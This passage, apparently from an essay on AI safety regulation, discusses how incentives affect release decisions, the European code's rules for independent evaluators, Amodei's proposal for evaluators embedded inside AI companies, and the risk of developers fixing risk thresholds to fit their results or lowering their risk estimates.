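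Tech Trenches is sceptical of the essay but believes that Anthropic moved a date. Anthropic had already described a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This liability can help outsiders trust a statement of fact, but it is much less useful for a judgement such as whether the safety work is finished.

Opponents of a release have the opposite incentive. A competitor that earns an extra $1 million for every week of delay would ask for another study whatever the last one found, and it could always name a gap because every threat model leaves something out. Some people who oppose AI development on principle might do the same for more sincere reasons.

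Before a study begins, a regulator could ask the developer and opponents of release which results would change their positions. A developer that would release the system whatever the result, or an opponent that would object whatever the result, is not using the study to decide. The question is harder for opponents to answer, because the developer holds most of the data and outsiders may not know enough to name a specific doubt. The regulator should therefore give independent reviewers access to the system before asking.

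### Outside reviewers and rules fixed in advance

The European code requires independent evaluators for many models. These evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, and they should get enough access and enough time, which means at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Where appropriate, they also test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because otherwise they could mistake a model that refuses to help attackers for one that can't help them.

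A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one that has already passed, or if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty, but the code lets it decide how much that uncertainty matters. A developer with an incentive to release early could easily decide that it matters little.

Amodei has proposed going further by having independent evaluators work inside each company, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026). They would have roughly the same access as staff, on the model of bank supervision. They could see how an analysis developed, including any tests the company ran but left out of its report. OpenAI has also said it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's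 *AI #197*. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions, so rotating them would be sensible.

Fixing a risk limit in advance prevents a developer from choosing one that suits its results. Koessler and colleagues count this protection against motivated reasoning as an advantage of risk thresholds, but they warn that a threshold also gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. Outside reviewers therefore most need to check the estimate, which a company can still manipulate after the limit is fixed.

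The European code offers only modest protection against a developer choosing its limits to fit its test results. The developer must approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but by then it may have seen most of the results. It can also revise the framework later, as long as it records what it changed and why. A stricter rule would make the developer file its limits and safety margin with the regulator before testing begins.

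Someone also has to decide what happens if the analysis is still inconclusive at the deadline. Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could stop the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds when adequate safety assurances were missing, even if nobody had identified an imminent threat. Developers would then have a strong reason to finish their analysis, because an inconclusive result could block release. But opponents of release would have a reason to prolong the uncertainty, so the regulator would need to say in advance what assurances it would accept.

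He argues that only a law could make every developer comply, because one company can undermine a voluntary agreement by breaking it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want common standards, so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Both arguments are convincing about competition, but they mean that the companies with the most to gain from lenient standards are helping to write them.
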